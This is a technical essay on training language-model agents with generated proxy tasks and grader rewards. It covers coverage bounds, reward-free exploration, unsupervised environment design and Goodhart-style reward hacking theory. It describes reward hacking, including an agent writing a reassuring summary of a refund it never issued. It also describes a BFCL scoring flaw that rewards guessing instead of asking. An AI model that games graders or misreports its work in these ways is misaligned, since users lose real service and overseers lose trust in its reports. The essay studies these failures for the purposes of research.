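# Training agents on proxy tasks and proxy rewards when the real ones are hidden

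## Training without the real tasks or the real reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring what it did, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers normally supply a set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts before training starts, but sometimes they have neither. Suppose a company has just built software tools that a program can operate, including a calendar, a payments system and a file store. The company wants an agent, meaning a language model that uses the tools on a person's behalf, ready for the customers who will arrive next year. There is no log of requests because nobody has made any, and nobody has written down what a well-handled request would look like.

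Developers who lack the real tasks and reward can create substitutes. They generate practice tasks from the tools, score the agent's attempts with a proxy reward (often from a second language model prompted to act as grader), and train on those scores, hoping the improvement carries over to the real tasks. That hope is reasonable, since an agent that has learned to move money for an invented customer can probably do it for a real one. But the agent could also become excellent at tasks nobody will ask for, or mostly learn what earns a pass from the grader.

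### The formal problem

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. For the company's agent, the states are the contents of the databases plus the conversation so far, and the actions are the available tool calls. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

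The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta$, gives the probability of each action in every state. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. The return of an attempt is the discounted sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the weights to make the average return high.

Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentEvolver*, a training system from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, wrote down the company's problem by taking parts away from this description. They keep the states, actions and transitions and drop the reward and the discount factor. What remains is a sandbox:

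$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P})$$

An agent can act in a sandbox, but the sandbox alone provides no standard for judging how well it does. *SkillMentor* (2026), a later system, also starts from a sandbox.

The things the agent will eventually face enter separately. The target tasks are a distribution $p_{\text{target}}(g)$ over tasks $g$, each with a goal state, such as the right refund having reached the right account. Each task has a true reward $R_g(s,a)$, which correctly scores action $a$ in state $s$ as a step towards that goal. Together they define the target objective:

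$$J_{\text{target}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p_{\text{target}}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_g(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$J_{\text{target}}$ is the total true reward the agent earns per task, averaged over many tasks sampled to match what real users ask for. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful attempt, and there is no discounting, then $J_{\text{target}}$ is the success rate on real requests. The numerical example below uses this case.

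During training the agent has access to neither $p_{\text{target}}$ nor $R_g$, so the developers put a substitute in each place. A proxy task generator turns the sandbox into a distribution of training tasks, $p_{\text{train}} = F_{\text{task}}(\mathcal{E})$. A second procedure, $F_{\text{reward}}$, takes the sandbox and a task and returns a proxy reward $\hat{R}_g$. In AgentEvolver, language models do most of the work in both. The proxy objective has the same shape as the target objective, with both substitutes in place:

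$$J_{\text{train}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim F_{\text{task}}(\mathcal{E})}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \hat{R}_g(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Zhai and colleagues aim to find an $F_{\text{task}}$ and an $F_{\text{reward}}$ for which training that increases $J_{\text{train}}$ also increases $J_{\text{target}}$. The definitions don't ensure that this happens. As written, $F_{\text{task}}$ takes only the sandbox as input, and the sandbox contains no information about future users beyond what can be inferred from the design of its tools. Any further resemblance between generated and real tasks has to come from added assumptions. Zhai and colleagues include some in their generator as a written statement of user preferences.

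### Reward error and task mismatch

The proxy objective can overstate the agent's real ability because the grader is wrong or because the tasks are wrong. To tell these apart we need one more quantity, the true reward on the generated tasks. Call it $J_{\text{mid}}$. Then

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{target}} = (J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{mid}}) + (J_{\text{mid}} - J_{\text{target}})$$

The left bracket is the reward error, which comes from replacing the proxy score with the true score on the same tasks. The right bracket is the task mismatch, where the generated tasks change to the target tasks and the true score is used throughout. The identity is trivial algebra, but it separates two problems with quite different remedies.

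The literature does not always distinguish them. *CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a task-generation method from the same laboratory, uses nearly the same notation but defines $J_{\text{train}}$ with the true reward $R_g$, which makes it $J_{\text{mid}}$ here. In practice, *CuES* also relies on an estimate of $R_g$, from a language model that compares each attempt with a recorded list of actions, so its formula omits the reward error that is still present in training.

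Suppose the company has two types of task. Type A tasks, such as looking up an appointment, need a single tool. Type B tasks need several tools in the right order. An automatic task generator could easily produce too many type A tasks, because a short exploration of the tools finds more simple tasks than complicated ones.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proxy tasks | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target tasks | 30% | 70% |
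| True success before training | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Proxy success after training | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| True success after training | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The three objectives after training follow by weighting:

- $J_{\text{train}} = 0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.82$
- $J_{\text{mid}} = 0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.73$
- $J_{\text{target}} = 0.3 \times 0.80 + 0.7 \times 0.45 = 0.555$

The developers see 82% on their dashboard, which is 26.5 points higher than the 55.5% their customers will get. Reward error accounts for 9 points of that gap, and task mismatch accounts for the other 17.5. Even a perfect grader would leave about two thirds of the gap, so this company should spend its next month on the task generator.

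The agent did improve, though. Its success rate on target tasks rose from 0.40 to 0.555, so a training signal can be a poor estimate of ability and still be worth training on. But training could also have made the agent worse at the target tasks. If it had improved on type A at the expense of type B, with true success on B falling to 0.20, its success rate on target tasks would have dropped from 0.40 to 0.38. True success on the proxy tasks would have risen from 0.40 to 0.68, so even accurate grading of those tasks would not have revealed the decline.

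The example assumes that a type A task from the generator is exactly as hard as a type A task from a customer, which is optimistic. The task mismatch and the reward error can also cancel. A harsh grader that passed only 62% of attempts on A and 29.5% on B would give $J_{\text{train}} = 0.555$, equal to $J_{\text{target}}$, even though the task mismatch would be as large as before. The sizes of the two errors also depend on the order of the steps. If we switch to the target tasks while still using the proxy score, the task mismatch is 0.20 and the reward error is 0.065. The advantage of the order used here is that it measures reward error on the tasks that the agent trains on.

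### Withheld, costly or unspecified

"The true objective is unavailable" can describe three rather different situations, and evidence from one does not automatically apply to another.

In the withheld case, the objective exists, but researchers hide it from the training process to test a method. AgentEvolver and CuES are examples. Their benchmarks come with tasks and scoring programs, but the researchers train on generated tasks and run the official test afterwards. This is the only case in which anyone can measure the gap between $J_{\text{train}}$ and $J_{\text{target}}$ directly. Splitting the gap into its two parts is harder, because a benchmark's scoring program often covers only the benchmark's own tasks. Generated tasks then have no correct check, so measuring $J_{\text{mid}}$ takes extra grading work. The training run does not see the official tasks, but the researchers know which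 benchmark they will report results on, and Zhai and colleagues prepared descriptions of the environment and of user preferences for each one.

Sometimes the real objective can be measured, but doing so takes money or time. A panel of customers could grade every attempt, or the company could wait a year and count complaints. Developers can instead grade a small sample and estimate the gap between the proxy score and real performance. With 50 graded requests and a true success rate of 0.555, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so developers would probably detect a task mismatch of 17.5 points but could easily miss a reward error of 9 points. The estimate also becomes outdated, since further training changes the agent.

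In the unspecified case, nobody has decided what the objective is. The company is in this position because it has not decided whether a refund that breaks a minor rule but pleases the customer counts as a success, and its future customers have not decided what to ask for. Until they make those choices, $J_{\text{target}}$ is undefined rather than unknown. What customers ask for may even depend on what the agent turns out to be good at.

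Papers in this area tend to motivate a method with one kind of case and test it on another. Mai and colleagues motivate theirs by observing that many realistic environments come with no training tasks, then test it on three benchmarks that have plenty. They could hardly do otherwise, because a method can't be tested against an unspecified objective. But applying the benchmark result to the company's situation is an extrapolation that needs a separate argument.

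### The training algorithm and its scores

Most of the language-model agents discussed here learn through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward counts only relative to the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

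Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those in attempts with a negative $\hat{A}_i$ less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, $\hat{A}_i$ is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. The group average replaces the separate model that older methods train to predict how well an attempt should go.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the task, so a generator has to produce tasks that the agent can do some of the time. A grader that adds 0.1 to every attempt's reward inflates $J_{\text{train}}$ but doesn't affect training, because subtracting the average removes the bonus. Grading errors steer the agent wrong only when they rank attempts at the same task incorrectly.

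Because a language model samples its actions at random, one attempt per task gives a noisy score. Zhai and colleagues therefore run eight independent attempts per task and report both avg@8, the average pass rate, and best@8, which gives a task full credit if any attempt succeeds. For example, an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has an expected avg@8 of 20% and an expected best@8 of about 83%. Avg@8 corresponds to $J_{\text{target}}$, since a customer who asks once gets one attempt. Best@8 is closer to measuring what the agent could do if someone picked out the good attempt.

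### AppWorld, WebShop and BFCL

AppWorld simulates everyday life on a phone or computer, with nine applications and about 100 fictional users. The agent writes code that operates the applications through 457 functions. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes AppWorld's 750 tasks as 250 scenarios with three similar tasks each. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models to work in teams, reports that a task involves 1.8 applications and 9.8 function calls on average, and that a program checks the final state of the database against hand-written conditions. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The designers set aside 168 tasks for a normal test and 417 for a harder one with applications that do not occur in training. The official training set is small, with 105 tasks in the original description and 90 in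 the release used by *When Should Agents Think?* (2026), a study of adaptive reasoning in agents.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products from amazon.com and 12,087 shopping instructions written by crowdworkers. The agent searches, clicks and buys a product. Its reward is the fraction of the instruction's requirements that the product meets, scaled down if the product is of the wrong type. For example, one instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. That makes four requirements: waterproof, soft sole, colour and price. A pair that meets all of them except waterproofing earns 0.75. Only a reward of exactly 1 counts as success, which human experts achieved on 59.6% of instructions. Yao and colleagues chose this matching rule to avoid paying people to judge every purchase,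 so WebShop's "true" reward is itself a cheaper substitute for human judgment.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model calls the right software functions with the right inputs. Research on generated tasks mostly uses its multi-turn part, in which a scripted user makes a series of requests involving a file system, a car, a trading account or travel bookings. After each turn, a program checks whether the state of the simulated system matches the reference and whether the agent obtained the information that the reference solution did.

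Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found a flaw in that check. The multi-turn part of version 4 has 800 items in four categories of 200. Two of the categories contain a turn where the user omits a necessary detail or a necessary function is missing, and under the official task definition the model should ask about it. The reference solution for that turn is empty, and the scoring program skips turns with empty solutions. The model therefore gets the same score on that turn whether it asks which stock the user wanted to buy or guesses.

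Liu and Han added one line to the prompt of OpenAI's gpt-5.4 telling it to act without asking, and its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. Its accuracy in deciding when to act and when to hold back barely changed (+1.1 points, 95% interval −2.5 to +4.8). CuES avoids this flaw because Mai and colleagues used only the base category, where the user supplies everything needed. But in any experiment on the affected categories, $R_g$ is the leaderboard's rule, so an agent can raise its measured $J_{\text{target}}$ by guessing more often.

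## What theory guarantees when the tasks are unknown

If the company's grader makes no errors, only the task mismatch remains. Theorists have proved several results for this case, which differ mainly in what they assume the developers know beforehand.

### The coverage bound

The simplest guarantee compares how often each task occurs in the two distributions. Let $f(g)$ be the agent's true failure rate on task $g$, and let $e$ be its average over the proxy tasks. Suppose that no task is more than $C$ times as likely in the target as in training, so that $p_{\text{target}}(g) \le C\, p_{\text{train}}(g)$ for every $g$. Since failure rates are never negative,

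$$\sum_g p_{\text{target}}(g) f(g) \;\le\; \sum_g C\, p_{\text{train}}(g) f(g) \;=\; C e$$

With $C = 4$ and $e = 0.05$, the agent fails at most 20% of target tasks. It fails exactly 20% if all its failures fall on tasks that customers request four times as often as the generator produces them.

The bound is often too weak to be useful. In the earlier example, type B tasks made up 20% of the proxy tasks and 70% of the target tasks, so $C = 3.5$. The true failure rate on the proxy tasks was $e = 0.27$, which gives a bound of 0.945 on the target failure rate, but the actual rate was 0.445. To guarantee a target failure rate below 10%, the company would need $e$ to be below about 2.9%.

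If customers request something that the generator never produces, no finite $C$ exists, and an agent could succeed on every training task yet fail all of these requests. If such requests make up a share $u$ of the target, and $C$ covers the rest, the bound becomes $Ce + u$, which requires an estimate of $u$. With $u = 0.10$, the 20% above becomes 30%.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves that a finite ratio is necessary as well as sufficient if losses can fall anywhere, since they could all fall on an uncovered case. The ratio applies to tasks and policies jointly, because an agent's behaviour determines which situations it gets into. Reinforcement learning theorists call this kind of ratio a concentrability coefficient. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs it with coverability, a lower bound on the coefficient that holds for any choice of training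 data and depends only on the environment and the set of policies under consideration.

We got $C = 3.5$ by treating all type B tasks as the same task. If we count every distinct request as its own task, generated and real requests almost never coincide, and $C$ is infinite again. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) has a similar problem with a different measure, total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Average reward can change by at most this distance times the range of the reward. For the company the distance is 0.5, so the failure rate is at most 0.27 + 0.5 = 0.77, slightly better than 0.945. But the distance between a finite pool of training cases and a continuous range of test cases can be 1, and then the bound rules nothing out. The distance also doesn't shrink as the agent improves,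 whereas $Ce$ falls to zero with $e$.

Another approach is to assume that similar tasks have similar outcomes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this assumption to bound the agent's shortfall from the best achievable return. If every test task lies within distance $r$ of some training task, the shortfall is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2Lr$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the corresponding training error and $L$ limits how fast outcomes can change as the task changes. The test tasks themselves don't have to appear in training. The difficulty is choosing the distance, which the paper's experiments approximate with hand-made descriptions of each task. Tasks with similar wording can have different outcomes. For example, an agent that treats "refund every order but the last" as "refund every order"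 would issue a refund it shouldn't.

*On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) also shows that learning from recorded data does not always require the recorded behaviour to overlap with the desired behaviour, so the requirement of a finite $C$ can be relaxed for problems with enough structure. People who train language-model agents rely on some such structure. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), which describes a system that writes its own tasks, informally assumes that training on generated tasks could help with real ones if the two share similarities and skills. The coverage bound does not take shared skills into account, so real transfer may be much better than the bound guarantees, but the bound gives no reason to expect this.

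### Exploring before there is a reward

Developers could instead learn everything useful about the environment before the tasks are known. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in the environment without any reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data without acting in the environment again.

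The data must therefore cover every part of the environment that could matter to some reward. Some states are almost unreachable whatever the agent does, so no algorithm can gather much data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state $\delta$-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it with probability at least $\delta$. An algorithm can ignore insignificant states, because an agent that hardly ever reaches a state can't gain or lose much there.

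For each state and step, their algorithm invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then trains policies to collect it. It saves all these policies and gathers data by running them at random. With enough training, the resulting data distribution $\mu$ satisfies, for every significant state $s$ at step $h$,

$$\max_{\pi, a} \frac{P_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH$$

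where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The numerator is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches $s$ and takes action $a$. This is a coverage ratio like $C$, except that it concerns states and actions, and the algorithm keeps it finite by construction. The agent then estimates the transition probabilities by counting and plans with the estimates. The policy it finds is within a chosen error $\epsilon$ of optimal for any number of rewards, with high probability, after roughly $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes (leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less at high accuracy).

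Jin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Learning for one known reward takes only about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$, so not knowing the reward increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of about $S$. Their proof uses states from which each action leads almost uniformly to many other states. With one known reward, a learner only has to find the action with the best average outcome, but if any reward might come later, it has to learn the whole distribution of next states for every action in every such state.

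*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raises the lower bound to $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ for environments whose transition rule may vary from step to step, which matches the best earlier algorithm up to logarithmic factors. It also studies the easier case where the reward comes from a fairly small class fixed in advance. The leading term then loses its extra factor of $S$, but only when the required accuracy is high. For the company, this suggests that even a rough list of what customers might want could greatly reduce the exploration needed.

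None of this scales directly to language-model agents. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the expression $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ comes to $10^{12}$ episodes. A database with 20 yes-or-no entries has about a million states, and the state of the company's sandbox also includes the whole conversation. The agent hardly ever sees the same state twice, so counting visits is ineffective.

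One remedy is to describe states by features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) adapts the two phases to environments that are linear in a set of features. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports a sample complexity of order $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ for a linear setting of this kind, where $d$ is the number of features and the bound no longer depends on $S$. This would greatly reduce the number of samples needed in an office-software sandbox if someone could find a modest set of features in which the sandbox is linear, but these theorems don't provide one.

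A second mismatch with the company's situation is that the planning phase begins with an exact reward function, for which the algorithm can compute a new policy, while the company's agent gets a sentence from a customer and has to act on it with the policy it already has. "Zero-shot" reinforcement learning comes closer to this, since the agent turns the reward into a short code and runs a policy it has already learned for that code. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) proposes to train such an agent for its average performance over an assumed distribution of rewards, which should ideally encompass the real one. This brings back the coverage problem, because a short code has to treat some different rewards as the same, and the assumed distribution also determines which distinctions are worth keeping.

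### An agent that sets its own tasks

In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018), the agent generates its own practice tasks and trains on them so that it can learn new tasks faster. It first receives the real reward at test time and has a handful of episodes to adapt to it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that some sets of invented tasks can prepare an agent for unknown tasks better than others, because all the tasks take place in the same environment. The rewards may change but the transition rule stays fixed, so what the agent learns about getting around remains useful. This doesn't contradict the "no free lunch" theorems, which state, roughly, that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, because tasks that share an environment are only some of those problems. The argument fails if the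 environment changes too, for example if the payments tool behaves differently after launch.

The main analysis concerns tasks in which the agent must end an episode in a particular goal state. The agent doesn't know which state is the goal, so it explores until it earns the reward and returns to that state from then on. If its exploration ends in state $g$ with probability $\rho(g)$, it needs $1/\rho(g)$ episodes on average to find the goal $g$. When goals follow a distribution $p(g)$, the expected search time is $\sum_g p(g)/\rho(g)$. The exploration policy that minimizes this time ends in each state with probability proportional to $\sqrt{p(g)}$.

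If there are two possible goals with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the best policy visits them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and needs 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 episodes on average, while uniform exploration needs 2. But if the developers were wrong and every task has the second goal, the tailored policy needs 4 episodes on average and the uniform one still needs 2. Uniform exploration is "minimax optimal" here because no other policy has a better worst case.

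So an agent that knows nothing about its future goals should practise on goals drawn uniformly from all states. To produce such goals, Gupta and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They give a policy a random code $z$ and maximise the mutual information between $z$ and the final state $s_T$:

$$I(s_T; z) = \mathcal{H}[s_T] - \mathcal{H}[s_T \mid z]$$

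$\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large when the final states vary widely across codes, and the second is small when each code leads to the same state every time. If the agent can reach every state reliably, the codes are spread evenly over all the states at the maximum.

The practical version uses an algorithm called DIAYN, which gives a policy a random code and trains a second network to guess that code from the states the policy visits. It then discards the policy and keeps the guessing network. Each code defines a practice task, which is to visit states from which the network would guess that code. A standard meta-learning method then trains an agent on these tasks. In three simulated movement problems, the resulting agents learned new tasks faster than agents starting from scratch. Even a guessing network with random weights produced useful practice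 tasks in two of the three.

The proof of minimax optimality assumes that actions have deterministic effects, that the agent can reach every goal, and that reward comes only at the end of an episode. It also compares only learners that remember nothing from their failed searches, which excludes even those that cross off states they have already tried. Gupta and colleagues extend the result from goal states to exact sequences of states and actions, which gives a generally loose worst-case bound for ordinary rewards.

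I think the worst-case standard is a bigger problem for the company than any of these technical conditions. No customer would ever want most of the possible states of its databases, such as every appointment moved to 3 a.m. Practising evenly on all of these states gives the best worst-case guarantee when a customer might want any of them, but real customers are far more predictable.

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) analysed an agent that keeps the policies learned by maximising mutual information, known as skills, and picks the best one when a reward arrives. They considered all the states a skill visits during an episode, not only the last one. Every skill is optimal for some reward. But under a mild regularity condition there are at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ distinct skills, and adding more codes only produces duplicates.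 Optimal behaviour can take up to $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ different forms. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are at most 10 distinct skills but up to about a million forms of optimal behaviour.

The same paper gives some support for using the skills as a starting point for learning, even though they are poor finished solutions. The skills' average state distribution is the best starting point for adapting to a worst-case reward, if the difficulty of adapting is measured by the information distance between the old and new state distributions. This assumes that the agent can directly adjust which states it visits, and Eysenbach and colleagues call such a step idealised.

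*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) proves that this family of objectives bounds how well the agent can reach goals downstream, provided that the skill objective matches the form of the goal-reaching task. The bound depends on how often the later goals require each skill. If they mostly require the same few skills, a larger and more varied collection may not help.

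### Regret and solvable tasks

A generator can also adapt to the agent by searching for tasks that the agent should be able to do but can't. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) starts from an environment with free parameters $\theta$, such as the wall positions in a maze. Developers specify the possible settings, and an algorithm chooses which ones to train on.

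If the algorithm samples settings at random, it seldom produces a real maze. If it tries to make the agent's score as low as possible, it walls off the goal, and the agent learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues use regret instead, meaning the difference between the best achievable return and the return that the agent gets:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta, \theta) - U(\pi, \theta)$$

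$U$ is the expected return and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for setting $\theta$. Regret is zero in an impossible maze, because even the best policy fails there, and in a maze the agent has already mastered. It is high only where success is possible and the agent falls short.

Since nobody knows $\pi^*_\theta$ in advance, PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, to stand in for it. An adversary builds a maze and both agents attempt it. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the main agent's return, so it is rewarded for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the main agent can't. If faster solutions earn higher returns, the easiest such maze gives the adversary the most reward, so the mazes get harder as the main agent improves. In one hand-designed test maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained by a score-minimising adversary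 and none for agents trained on random mazes.

A minimax-regret policy minimises its largest regret over all settings. Dennis and colleagues prove that such a policy succeeds in every setting where success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the variation among successes or among failures. Under these conditions, a policy that succeeds wherever possible has regret below that gap in every setting. Any policy that fails in a solvable setting has regret of at least the gap there, so it can't be a minimax-regret policy.

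Other ways of choosing a policy lack this property. Suppose success means scoring at least 75. One policy scores 75 in each of five settings, and five other policies each score 100 in four settings and 0 in the fifth. Those five average 80, so a developer who weights all settings equally would pick one of them and get a policy that fails completely in one setting. The policy that always scores 75 never has regret above 25, and minimax regret selects it.

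When no single policy is best on every task, the same caution can lower average performance. For example, one agent might succeed on 95% of common requests and 60% of rare ones, and another on 70% of both. If perfect success is possible on each type alone, their largest regrets are 0.40 and 0.30, so minimax regret favours the second agent. But if only 2% of requests are rare, the first agent succeeds on about 94% of all requests, compared with 70% for the second.

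The guarantee also applies only if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no participant can do better by changing its own strategy. For PAIRED, the adversary and antagonist must also jointly play their best response. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training may not converge. If the antagonist is too weak, a solvable task that neither agent can do also looks exactly like an impossible one. Later work has tried to address both problems. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that provably converges in the zero-sum version of the game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Because its objective is nonconvex, convergence alone does not establish that the agent has found the best policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) works on better estimates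 of regret. Other researchers have tested whether minimax-regret training prevents goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

### What each result takes as given

All four approaches leave something about the tasks unknown, but each replaces the missing knowledge with a different assumption.

| Approach | What developers must know or assume | What can remain unknown | Guarantee |
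|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage bound | A limit $C$ on the ratio of task frequencies; the true failure rate on proxy tasks | The exact target frequencies | Failure on the target is at most $Ce$ |
| Reward-free exploration (Jin and colleagues) | A small, finite set of states; fixed dynamics; the exact reward before planning | The reward during exploration | A near-optimal policy for every reward |
| Self-proposed goals (Gupta and colleagues) | Fixed, deterministic dynamics; real reward during adaptation | Which goals will occur | Shortest worst-case search among learners without memory |
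| Minimax regret (Dennis and colleagues) | The range of possible settings; a correct reward in each | How often each setting occurs | Success wherever possible, if one policy can achieve it and training reaches equilibrium |

Every guarantee in the table depends on the true reward. The company has only its grader, so it can't apply any of them as they stand. For instance, PAIRED's adversary could earn its reward by finding tasks where a faulty grader wrongly passes the antagonist.

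The table also assumes a fixed target. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) instead lets the distribution of user tasks depend on the agent. It separates two measures of improvement. One compares the old and new agents on the tasks the old agent receives, and the other compares them when each is given the tasks it would itself attract.

The two can give opposite results. Suppose an update raises success on ordinary requests from 60% to 70% and on disputes from 20% to 40%. Disputes were 10% of the old agent's work, so on that mix success rises from 56% to 67%. But if customers respond by bringing the new agent more disputes, until they make up half its work, its success rate will be 55%, below the old agent's 56%. For a task generator that matched the old mix exactly, this shift raises $C$ from 1 to 5.

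## What theory says about maximising an imperfect reward

Even if the company's generated tasks matched its customers' requests exactly, its grader could still be wrong. With the tasks fixed, let $J$ be the true return on them (the earlier $J_{\text{mid}}$) and $\hat{J}$ the proxy return ($J_{\text{train}}$). Training pushes $\hat{J}$ up, and the danger is reward hacking, where the agent gains proxy reward in a way that doesn't serve the true objective. For example, it might write a confident summary of a refund it never issued.

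### Nearly every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\hat{J}(\pi) < \hat{J}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

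Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms. It becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. Cleaning all three rooms 90% of the time and none otherwise earns 1.8 in proxy reward on average and is worth 2.7 to the owner. Always cleaning just the attic and bedroom scores 2 on both, so it earns more proxy reward but is worth less to the owner.

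Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. The weights are the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure. Unless two linear functions point in the same direction or one is constant, some small change in the occupancy measure raises one and lowers the other, and the set of all stochastic policies allows small changes in every direction.

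The result still holds if the policies are restricted to those whose proxy return is close to the best possible, or to those that are almost deterministic, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction. It does not hold for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment. For any such set, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. But to check that a particular proxy is unhackable, developers would need to know how the true reward ranks the policies.

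The definition is very strict. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. So if the company's proxy is hackable, its agent may or may not get worse.

### Why true return rises and then falls

The usual wording of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In reinforcement learning, the true return often improves for a while and then declines as the proxy return keeps rising. Researchers have also measured this pattern in language models. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern with the geometry of occupancy measures.

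The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it. The angle between two rewards, after removing any part that no change of policy can affect, measures how far they disagree. An angle of zero means that they rank all policies identically. Training roughly follows the steepest path for the proxy, so it starts off in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward, and training starts away from the faces, the true return must rise at first. When the path hits a face, it turns and follows the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. That direction can be more than 90 degrees from the true reward, in which case the true return falls.

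Suppose the company's agent splits its actions among three options. Working on the request earns 1 of true reward and 1 from the grader, writing a reassuring summary earns 0.5 of true reward and 2 from the grader, and idling earns nothing from either.

| | Work | Summary | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Idle time used up | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
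| End of training | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

While idle time remains, extra summaries replace idling and the customer benefits. Once it runs out, every further summary replaces work.

How often training on a proxy lowers the true return depends on the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in many small simulated environments, with proxies that blended the true reward with an unrelated random one. True return fell at some point in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they built the proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often a language-model grader would cause a fall.

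Their remedy is to stop training early. The developers need an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards. They then watch how much proxy return each step gains per unit of change in the occupancy measure $\eta$, and stop at policy $\pi_i$ as soon as

$$\frac{\hat{J}(\pi_{i+1}) - \hat{J}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert M\hat{R} \rVert$$

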